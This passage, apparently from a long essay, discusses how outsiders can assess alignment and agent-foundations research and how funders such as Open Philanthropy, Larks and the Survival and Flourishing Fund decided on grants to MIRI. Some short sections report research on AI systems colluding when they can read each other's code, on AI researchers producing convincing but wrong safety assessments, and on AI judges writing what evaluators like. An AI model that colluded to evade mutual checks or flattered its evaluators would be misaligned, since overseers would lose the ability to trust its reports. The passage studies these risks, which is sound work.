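Insiders can also publish a problem and say what would count as solving it before anyone has a result. Nobody can then accuse them of calling whatever they happened to prove important. Levine's survey is written for mathematicians, and its open problems require no experience in AI safety. One concerns the version of FairBot with a limited search. Two copies cooperate once the limit is high enough, but the theorem doesn't establish how high that is in practice. Levine asks for a bound and suggests starting with a table of the smallest limit at which two particular programs cooperate. Lean could check a proof of the bound.

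Levine offers no prize money. A prize would give skeptics a reason to try, and would leave a record of how many people tried and failed. If a prize had drawn prediction-market specialists to Garrabrant's 2015 question about logical uncertainty, we would know whether they found it easy.

Prizes are less useful when insiders have to pick the winner. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, held a contest in 2022 for ways to get an AI to report what it knows, and its own researchers judged the entries. Insiders may also post only the problems they expect someone to solve. According to MIRI, much of the progress comes before there is a precise problem to post. As AI gets better at finding proofs, choosing the problem becomes a larger share of the work, and a list of solved problems doesn't show which theorems, in Levine's words, "deserve the effort."

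Predictions about real AI systems come closer to being public evidence of progress, because they bear on whether a theory is relevant to those systems. Ngo got few such predictions from Yudkowsky in 2021, but newer theorems about agents may be a better source. Levine describes one such theorem by Richens and Everitt. Roughly, if an agent keeps making nearly the best choice however someone alters its surroundings, then its choices reveal an approximately correct model of what causes what.

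Suppose an agent picks one of two treatments for a group of patients. It believes that the old treatment cures half of all patients and that the new one cures 20% of those without a certain gene. An experimenter wants to know what it believes about patients who have the gene, so the experimenter varies their share of the group and tells the agent the share each time. If the agent switches to the new treatment when the share reaches 60%, it must consider the two equally good at that point. Writing *p* for the cure rate it expects among patients with the gene,

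0.6*p* + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5, so *p* = 0.7.

If the new treatment really cures 90% of these patients, the agent's model is wrong, and a better-informed agent would have switched at about 43%.

Researchers could try this on AI agents in environments they control and see whether the most capable agents have the most accurate models. The experiment couldn't disprove the theorem, but the theorem might not apply, because it assumes that the experimenter knows the agent's goal, that the agent's decision doesn't alter the circumstances that determine its score, and that the experimenter can learn the agent's exact policy under every alteration. Levine lists the number of noisy observations that would be enough as an open problem. Even a clear success wouldn't show how the agent stores its model internally or whether its goals are safe.

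Another prediction comes from simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, in which programs cooperated more when they could see more of each other's code. They treat this cooperation as a model of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to keep each other in check. If language models behave the same way, developers should limit what such systems can learn about one another. But someone who had never heard of Löb's theorem might have made the same prediction, so a successful test would give the theory only modest support unless the theory also correctly predicted how much cooperation would increase.

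### Breaking an agenda into parts

A group with a distant goal can divide it into problems on which outsiders can check progress now. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives his own view of how far ARC has got in doing this. ARC works on alignment theory, but not on agent foundations in MIRI's sense.

ARC wants to estimate how often an AI model would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. The usual way to estimate a neural network's average behavior is to run it on many random inputs, but this will probably miss a disaster that occurs once in a billion runs. ARC is instead trying to calculate the estimate from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Such methods, which ARC calls "mechanistic", must never rely on the assumption that unexamined behavior resembles examined behavior.

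The account's example of this is estimating how many numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. If 60 of the first 100 numbers someone checks do, sampling gives an estimate of 60% for all of them. A mechanistic estimate counts those 60 but still assumes one half for the rest, unless someone can give a reason to expect otherwise.

ARC conjectures that, for any type of network, some mechanistic method does at least as well as sampling on average over networks with random weights. ARC has a more efficient method than sampling for one simple type, the multilayer perceptron. Anyone can check this by running both methods and comparing their errors and running times, even if they don't believe the result will ever make AI safer. The researcher says that such problems are ideal for "parcelling out" to academics, each of whom can take a kind of network or program they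 already understand.

Other parts of the agenda are much less accessible. Problems about realistic data still require too much background to give to outsiders, though he expects this to change. ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". It also hopes to detect when a model gives a good-looking answer for the wrong reasons, but nobody has stated this as a well-defined conjecture, and he couldn't begin to explain how it would work. He considers the question of what to align an AI to the most neglected part.

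This candor shows outsiders where insight is still missing. ARC needs to find and describe the structure that training puts into a network, but it doesn't yet fully understand even one nontrivial example. He writes that good toy examples would be "a huge win" and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". He sets no deadline, so a critic can't say when failure has gone on long enough to count as a warning.

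Dividing an agenda into subproblems for outsiders can make it seem further along than it is. Outsiders will solve the parts they can understand, and a growing list of solved parts may hide that nobody has worked on the hardest one. The division can also hide what is interesting about the whole, as it did for reviewers who saw only one of MIRI's two papers on logical uncertainty. A group that hands out its subproblems should therefore publish its reasons for thinking the answers will combine.

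### When AI does the research

The need for public evidence becomes more urgent if AI systems start to produce conceptual research in bulk. A few insiders can read a few papers a month. If no one else can recognize progress, they won't keep up with thousands of AI systems doing research.

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields they track a number, such as how well a model predicts text. In what he calls normal science, they rely on experiments or on formal methods such as mathematical proof. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. He considers humanity's record at this weak, and his main examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future. He counts attempts to formalize agency as conceptual research, along with *Logical Induction*.

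Mathematicians can check whether the proofs in *Logical Induction* are correct, but people still have to settle by argument whether a ban on exploitable prices is a good account of reasoning and whether that account will help make AI safe.

Carlsmith points out that people also judge research by where it came from. A reader who can't follow a colleague's argument may still know that the colleague is honest and trying hard. This is harder to know about an AI system, which may have learned to write whatever its judges tend to like. Human experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so he asks whose standard an AI doing this research should meet. He proposes automating experimental alignment research first and using it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't require major conceptual breakthroughs beforehand.

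*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK's AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic. It argues that AI researchers with no intention of deceiving anyone could still produce a convincing safety assessment that is catastrophically wrong. It attributes the danger to tasks that lack clear criteria and that people systematically misjudge, such as deciding which research directions are worth pursuing. MIRI asked its funder to trust this kind of judgment.

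An example from Cooper and colleagues' dataset shows how plausible a bad argument can be. Someone claims to derive a moral conclusion from two non-moral premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", but this is mistaken because the premise only reports what she believes. A better critique is that the second premise is the moral one, since calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three experts gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, gave it 0.9 and praised its precision.

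*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines an enlarged version of this dataset with tests of consistency and decision theory. Newer models had scored steadily higher since late 2024, and in August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91. One model answered 98% of the decision theory questions correctly, many of them about agents that face copies of themselves, a favorite subject of MIRI's. Models are still well short of the ceiling at rating arguments, which Cooper and colleagues estimate to be about 85. A score of 100 on that scale would mean perfect correlation with the experts, according to Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress.

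Tests of AI judges on scientific ideas give mixed results. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) compared AI judges with 25,139 expert ratings and found no correlation above 0.35. The AI judges also rated AI-written hypotheses as more novel than those of human scientists, which the experts' ratings did not support. *InsightPro* (2026) used the much newer GPT-6 Astra and only 72 research ideas. Its scores correlated with those of three experts at 0.59, while the experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57. Soundness was the exception, and the experts also agreed least on it. *Tampered ML* (2026) found a possible reason, which is that models sometimes gave a tampered experimental design credit for the detail that ruined it.

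In mathematics, soundness is the easiest quality to judge because a proof checker can verify it. So AI may soon handle much of the routine judging in agent foundations, including whether a proof holds and whether an objection applies to the argument it criticizes. But a model that agrees with experts as closely as they agree with each other can't establish which expert is right when they disagree. A donor who trained one AI judge on Yudkowsky's opinions and another on Christiano's would still have to decide which judge to trust.

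### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai gave a different reason to care about legibility. Some safety problems are legible to company leaders and policymakers, who are therefore unlikely to release an AI system while those problems look unsolved. Others are so obscure that leaders may release the system even if they remain unsolved. Solving a legible problem removes an obstacle to release, leaving less time for the illegible ones. Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems may do little good, or even cause harm, and that the most valuable work is to make illegible problems legible.

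Dai's argument is that important problems are obscure, whereas MIRI's complaint in 2016 was that reviewers couldn't see its progress. Anyone can understand why an AI should let people switch it off, but few could tell whether a given theorem helps achieve that. Conversely, anyone can find out that the question of how DupocBot fares against CupodBot has an answer, though few people see why the question matters. So even if Dai is right, researchers can still owe outsiders evidence of progress.

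His argument suggests a risk in publishing such evidence. A company leader who hears that a computer has verified a theorem about safe AI may think the problem is solved, even though the theorem covers only an idealized program.

Critics in the discussion mostly attacked the assumption that leaders will hold back a system with obvious unsolved problems, which one critic called "the halt assumption". That critic noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, began calling itself MechaHitler. Dai replied that the argument still works if "legible" problems are replaced by whichever problems would delay a release. That keeps the argument valid, but if hardly any problems delay a release, solving a problem will rarely bring the release forward.

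Another commenter distrusted any argument that a real problem should be left unsolved because other people might react badly, and mentioned the standard answer that "good things are good". Dai answered that people who build more capable AI could say the same. The critic of the halt assumption also feared that the essay would draw scarce talent away from urgent problems and into "fruitless navel-gazing". He or she asked for examples of problems that had once seemed obscure and now obviously mattered.

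Dai had left examples out on purpose, expecting most readers to misunderstand an illegible problem or dismiss it as unreal. That may be true, but someone with no real problem could give the same excuse. He soon listed some in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, including the possibilities that power granted by AI will corrupt the people who receive it and that human morality is partly an accident of competition for status. An educated reader can understand either from one sentence, so at least these two problems are less obscure than he feared. Showing that they are urgent is much harder, and one critic thought most of Dai's philosophical problems could wait until people had built an AI that accepts correction.

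Dai doubted that anyone could make everything on the list legible to the people who matter. He had some hope that future AI advisers could come to understand the problems, but many of the problems are philosophical, so the advisers would first have to be good at philosophy.

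## How funders and donors responded to requests for trust

When MIRI asked for money, nobody had run a teaching trial or an explain-back test, so donors had to rely on much weaker evidence. Few of them could assess the mathematics, and even fewer could tell whether it would make AI safer.

### Karnofsky asks for endorsements

In a conversation with GiveWell (2011), the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, named the investor Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as endorsers of its work. Tallinn had spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to the institute's ideas. He found nobody and became a donor. GiveWell's interviewer said that talking to Tallinn might help change his own mind.

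A year later, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky was still unpersuaded. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) argued that if the institute were making its case well, claims with such enormous implications should have won it more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he had found no statement from either that agreed with the institute's specific views. He also wanted the institute to test itself by achieving something that outsiders would recognize, such as a commercially viable invention. He thought it more than 90% likely that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" AI goals would not matter.

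Some supporters told Karnofsky that endorsements didn't matter, because the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. He considered this a form of Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger talks someone out of their money by promising a huge but very unlikely reward. He also denied that donors should support a group just because no one else is working on the problem, since they could put their money into a fund reserved for such risks and wait for a better group.

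In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), the institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, conceded that the complaint about its lack of endorsements was "generally true" and said that, as far as he knew, the institute hadn't tried very hard to get them. He said commercial inventions would mostly distract it from its mission. He denied that the institute relied on tiny probabilities, since it argued that the chance of a large impact was not tiny.

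Karnofsky replied that the standard should depend on the mission. Donors can hold a group with a narrow task to the particular results it promises, but they have less to check when a group will do whatever reduces the risk from AI, so they need more confidence in its people. By that rule, MIRI should have become easier to fund after 2013, when it narrowed its focus to technical research. It started producing papers that outsiders could review, but they still had trouble telling whether the papers served the mission.

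### Half a million dollars despite the reviews

By 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, and its decision on MIRI was based mainly on his judgment and that of Beckstead and Dewey. Beckstead and Amodei had both commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 criticism, so they already knew the dispute when they came to the review.

A grant of $1.5 million a year would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers, but Open Philanthropy decided against it, mainly because it had strong reservations about the research. It thought someone could make a case for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000 as the amount that would most accurately signal its view that MIRI had substantial value but had not earned full funding. It expected to give similar amounts to strong academic groups, though not to the strongest.

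Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for supporting MIRI did not depend on the reviewed papers. Its advisers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having described the alignment problem early and in detail. MIRI had also inspired or helped other researchers, and Open Philanthropy thought it might do good again in unpredictable ways. MIRI's senior staff had spent several times as much effort on the review as charities typically did when GiveWell paid them to take part in one. MIRI was also unusually pessimistic about the standard approaches to safety, which might make it good at seeing how they could fail.

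Open Philanthropy also doubted its own assessment. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, because traditional funders were unlikely to pay for such work. This argument would justify supporting almost any obscure project, so Open Philanthropy put a time limit on it. It would probably renew the grant after a year, but was unlikely to keep funding MIRI beyond two or three years without a stronger case that the research was valuable. MIRI could meet this standard by making a case for relevance that was easier to evaluate, producing impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or doing good in some other way.

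The grant therefore gave MIRI time to produce better evidence, but it was too small to pay for one promising source, prizes for open technical questions. Soares had told Open Philanthropy that a budget of $3–4 million a year, with two years of reserves, would free him from extra fundraising. MIRI would put anything beyond that into the prizes, and would have liked $5 million for them. Because MIRI ranked the prizes below its own growth, a cautious funder's grant did not cover them.

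### What a 10% chance can pay for

In his 2017 assessment, Dewey gave mature agent design only about a 10% chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI, but he still wanted someone to fund some of it. Other funders and AI researchers were likely to neglect the work, so Open Philanthropy's money could make a difference if it turned out to matter. MIRI could also spend more money immediately, whereas most technical safety research needed a lot of the funder's staff time as well.

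Dewey expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's technical grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks from AI. Agent design attracted few AI researchers, so it was worse for that purpose. He wanted enough work on it that other researchers would come across it and the field would probably find out if it was more important than it seemed. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and was ambivalent about funding its expansion.

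A calculation with invented numbers shows how someone can reasonably want to fund a long shot but refuse to fund it fully. Suppose $500,000 spent on other safety research has an expected value of 5 units. If agent design works, the first $500,000 a year spent on it is worth 100 units, because it keeps the approach alive and may reveal whether it deserves more. The second $500,000 is worth 40 units, because it pays for work on less urgent questions, and the third is worth 20.

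| Yearly funding | Value if the approach works | Expected value at a 10% chance | Chance needed to match other research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $500,000 | 100 | 10 | 5% |
| Second $500,000 | 40 | 4 | 12.5% |
| Third $500,000 | 20 | 2 | 25% |

A funder who thinks the chance is 10% should pay for the first $500,000 and spend the rest elsewhere. One who thinks it is 1% should give nothing, and one who thinks it is 30% should give the full $1.5 million.

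High stakes are a reason to fund AI safety, but they don't help a funder choose between two approaches to it. A supporter might argue that the values in the table should be a hundred times larger because the survival of humanity is at stake, and even a 1% chance would then seem to justify the full amount. But other safety research is also meant to prevent a catastrophe, so its 5 units should grow a hundredfold too, and the percentages in the last column stay the same.

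### One review and $3.75 million

In October 2017, sooner than it had planned, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. That is $1.25 million a year, two and a half times the earlier rate and close to the figure it had rejected. The main new evidence was the very positive review of logical induction.

The reviewer's standing mattered a lot because Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody as distinguished in machine learning, and as interested in AI safety, who was comparably excited about MIRI's technical work. It also said it would not generally make such a large grant to a lab on the basis of one review, and that this one counted because it added to the original case for MIRI. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left it skeptical that the research was valuable, but it had become more convinced that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of proving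 extremely valuable.

Open Philanthropy also had a reason to avoid making a large grant to MIRI in 2016 that was unrelated to the quality of MIRI's work. It had made few grants in AI safety, so a large one would have looked like a strong endorsement. By late 2017 it had made several more and was less worried about this.

In the invented example, the funder would pay the full $1.5 million a year if the chance that agent design works rose from 10% to 25%. A favorable review would raise it that much if work that will help were three times as likely to receive one as work that won't. That is a modest requirement for an enthusiastic review from an excellent researcher. But the review would have to be evidence that the work will help make AI safe, and Open Philanthropy discussed the review mainly as evidence of the work's technical quality, which Open Philanthropy had found hard to judge.

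The strength of the evidence also depends on how many comparable researchers had read *Logical Induction* without being excited by it. Suppose a reviewer of this caliber has a 40% chance of being excited by important work and a 10% chance of being excited by unimportant work. One excited reviewer then favors importance by 4 to 1. Each unexcited reviewer multiplies those odds by 60/90, or two-thirds, so three of them would nearly cancel out the excited one (4 × (2/3)³ ≈ 1.2). Open Philanthropy did not say how many there were.

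A critic in an online discussion found this disturbing. The new grant was more than seven times as large as the old one, but the public explanation was far shorter. The critic asked how Open Philanthropy had evaluated MIRI, and Open Philanthropy answered that it had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning and did not have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. The critic noted that the European Research Council's starting grants are about €1.5 million, and thought Open Philanthropy should have invited proposals from many groups and had a panel of experts choose among them.

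The comparison of sizes is a little unfair, since a starting grant supports one researcher's team and MIRI was a whole institute. The complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, because a donor who couldn't judge MIRI's work now had to trust Open Philanthropy's opinion of an anonymous person's opinion of it. But a panel might not have served Open Philanthropy's purpose. Open Philanthropy's four advisers already resembled a panel, and on balance they remained doubtful. A panel that decides by majority will tend to reject work that one excellent expert loves and the others don't, so it is a poor way to find long shots.

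### Donors who gave anyway

The donor who thought Open Philanthropy's graduate-student comparison was unfair gave to MIRI for the first time in 2016, mostly for reasons that required no inside knowledge. Other AI safety research was growing quickly and needed people more than money, whereas MIRI had just missed its fundraising target. The donor very roughly estimated that this difference favored MIRI by a factor of 5 to 20 for someone giving money rather than labor.

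This donor was not convinced by MIRI's agenda or any other, but saw this as a good reason to support a range of them, and MIRI's share of the field was shrinking. The donor had considered whether withholding money might push MIRI to change direction, but thought it friendlier to give and state the concerns openly. A former MIRI executive then working at Open Philanthropy also donated that year, for similar reasons.

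In the discussion that followed, a member of MIRI's board made a more ambitious case for trust. The board member described research as starting with a vague idea in one person's mind, then becoming an intuition the researcher can share with a few officemates, then something many people in the field find interesting without agreeing on its value, and finally work the whole field recognizes as valuable. Much of this work proves illusory along the way. The board member thought that no AI safety research had yet reached the last stage. The historian Thomas Kuhn had described other young sciences in a similar condition.

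If so, evaluations are unreliable just when researchers most need money. The board member wanted researchers to have secure funding and choose their own problems, because requiring work that funders can understand may steer researchers away from the best problems. With this freedom and security, the typical researcher might achieve less, but the board member expected the best work to improve and thought it provided most of the value.

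The donor objected that clear explanation also helps the researchers, who may discover while writing an idea down that they didn't understand it. The two largely agreed in the end that researchers should work hard to explain their work but shouldn't choose topics because they are easy to explain. The board member admitted that funders would find it hard to reward good explanations without also rewarding the choice of easy topics, since they can most easily observe whether the research makes sense to them.

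The board member and the donor still disagreed about MIRI. The board member guessed that it put about half its research effort into clarity, while the donor suspected that it put in too little and had not tried hard enough to learn the skill. Another participant had promised to write up an idea from a MIRI workshop on decision theory. The participant could explain the idea fairly easily at a party but got completely lost trying to write it down, and thought that much of what MIRI knew was folklore of this kind. The board member's argument supports patience with such ideas for a while. But a funder with a fixed budget still has to try to distinguish an idea at the officemate stage from a mirage, and the argument doesn't provide a way to do that.

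### Trust without papers

In November 2018 MIRI asked for much more trust when it announced that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release one, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. Secrecy had a plausible purpose, because some results about how to make AI safe could also help people make it more powerful. But MIRI published very little that year, so donors had almost nothing new to assess.

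The decision was hard for a donor who writes as Larks and had begun publishing annual comparisons of AI safety charities in 2016. Larks read the papers and compared each group's output with its budget. In the 2016 comparison, Larks called *Logical Induction* very impressive, but admitted to not really following the mathematics of *Inductive Coherence*. Larks also criticized Open Philanthropy for concentrating on papers by newer staff. Larks thought good new hires could hide a decline, just as a company's growing new division can hide the decline of its main business. In 2017, Larks called MIRI's work "a long-shot bet" on its particular view of the future, but thought MIRI was "basically irreplaceable" if that view was right.

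Larks did not want donors to push researchers into publishing something dangerous. But a group could also call its work too dangerous to publish because it had produced nothing publishable, or because it enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets. Larks considered two ways to tell these cases apart. Donors could rely on researchers with an exceptionally strict moral code, but Larks didn't think the staff at MIRI, or at many other organizations, met that standard. Or a few large donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to everyone else, but Larks didn't know of any such arrangement at MIRI.

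Larks had donated to MIRI for many years but stopped in 2018 because of its lack of disclosure. MIRI's large budget and reserves were a further reason. Some of the money went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, whose published work had impressed Larks.

The refusal followed from a rule that Larks applied to every charity. People who know a new organization well should fund it first, and less expert donors can take over as it matures and produces results that others can verify, just as private investors back a small company before the public buys shares. MIRI was eighteen years old in 2018, but by withholding its results it was asking small donors to take a risk better suited to early investors.

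One commenter later argued that the policy had barely reduced the scrutiny MIRI received, because most academics and companies had ignored MIRI even when it published freely. A few outsiders, such as Christiano and Wei Dai, had engaged, but they mostly said they didn't see why the approach would work, and the commenter doubted that more papers would draw much more feedback from them. Someone replied, as a counterexample, that Open Philanthropy had changed its mind about MIRI's technical work after *Logical Induction*. The commenter agreed, and for that reason wanted MIRI to write up a few clear results over the next few years.

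MIRI had already used something like the arrangement Larks wanted when it let Dewey and Christiano review logical induction in confidence. Under that arrangement, small donors would still have had to trust someone, but they could have chosen a judge who didn't work for MIRI.

In 2019 Larks's opinion of the policy hadn't changed. Larks wrote that history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams that spent years on pointless work. MIRI said that year that its progress had been slower than expected, but Larks gave this little weight because charities' reports about themselves mostly reflect how optimistic or pushy they are. That reasoning makes sense for boasts, but bad news deserves more weight. In 2020 MIRI admitted that it had made limited progress, which bore out its 2019 report.

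### Grants set by a committee

In February 2019, three months after MIRI announced the policy, Open Philanthropy recommended another two-year grant to MIRI, on top of the one from 2017. MIRI (2019) told supporters that the grant was initially $2,112,500, and also reported $600,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records an addition in November that brought the grant's total to $2,652,500. In April 2020, Open Philanthropy recommended $7,703,750, its largest grant to MIRI up to then, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020).

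Open Philanthropy made these increases after changing how it chose the amount. Instead of a single program officer deciding, a small committee of its own staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organizations each made a judgment, and Open Philanthropy averaged them. A stronger public case for the research did not drive the increases. Open Philanthropy said in 2019 that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had before, and repeated this in 2020.

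Averaging gives the most enthusiastic committee member a lot of influence. If four members would give $1 million and the fifth would give $8 million, the average is $2.4 million. This may be a good way to fund long shots, where one well-informed believer can matter more than several lukewarm colleagues. But an outsider who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the whole committee moderately approved of MIRI or one member admired it.

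The figure also doesn't reliably show Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI, because MIRI's spending grew from $1.65 million in 2015 to $6 million in 2019. If Open Philanthropy paid out the 2017 and 2019 grants evenly, the two together provided about $2.6 million a year while they overlapped, or 43% of what MIRI spent in 2019. Open Philanthropy had said in 2017 that it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, so its support could double as that budget grew, without any rise in its confidence.

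Larks disliked this practice of paying half because it left the rest to donors with less time and expertise, who each had to repeat the research or do without it. Trust could also become circular. A small donor may give to MIRI because Open Philanthropy does, and if Open Philanthropy then matches MIRI's growing budget, it is partly responding to that donor's trust in its own judgment.

The four grants totaled about $14.6 million, nearly five times the $3 million over two years that Open Philanthropy had declined to give in 2016. The later pessimism of MIRI's leaders about agent foundations doesn't show that the grants were a mistake, because a bet with a 10% chance of success usually fails. But the public record shows no favorable answer to Open Philanthropy's original question of whether the research was relevant to making AI safe.

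### After MIRI's change of course

Since the Agent Foundations team left MIRI in 2024, most applicants for this kind of funding have been small groups and individual researchers. They can't cite an institute's history, and a funder can reject one of them without ending the field. Funders choose among them in quite different ways.

Tallinn, whose support had interested GiveWell in 2011, became the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund's recommenders each estimate how much good each additional amount of money would do if given to each applicant, and a computer program combines their estimates into a set of grants. The fund designed this process to favor projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone finds acceptable. An applicant therefore has to convince one informed person, which is roughly what happened with logical induction in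 2017. The Long-Term Future Fund, in which a few managers allocate money from many donors, has made smaller grants to individuals, including Wentworth. A small grant for a fixed period lets a funder review a researcher's work before paying for more.

In early 2025, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. Most of the topics it listed involved experiments on existing AI models, in keeping with the view its advisers had taken in 2016. The list also included some theory, such as ways to estimate how often a model will do something rare and harmful, which is the problem ARC works on.

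The UK's AI Security Institute took another approach in July 2025, when it launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It published lists of open problems under established subjects, such as computational complexity, learning theory and game theory, and invited specialists in those subjects to apply. A specialist can judge such a proposal without first absorbing years of unwritten background. This suits researchers whose questions already belong to a recognized field, but others will probably do better with a fund where one convinced recommender is enough.
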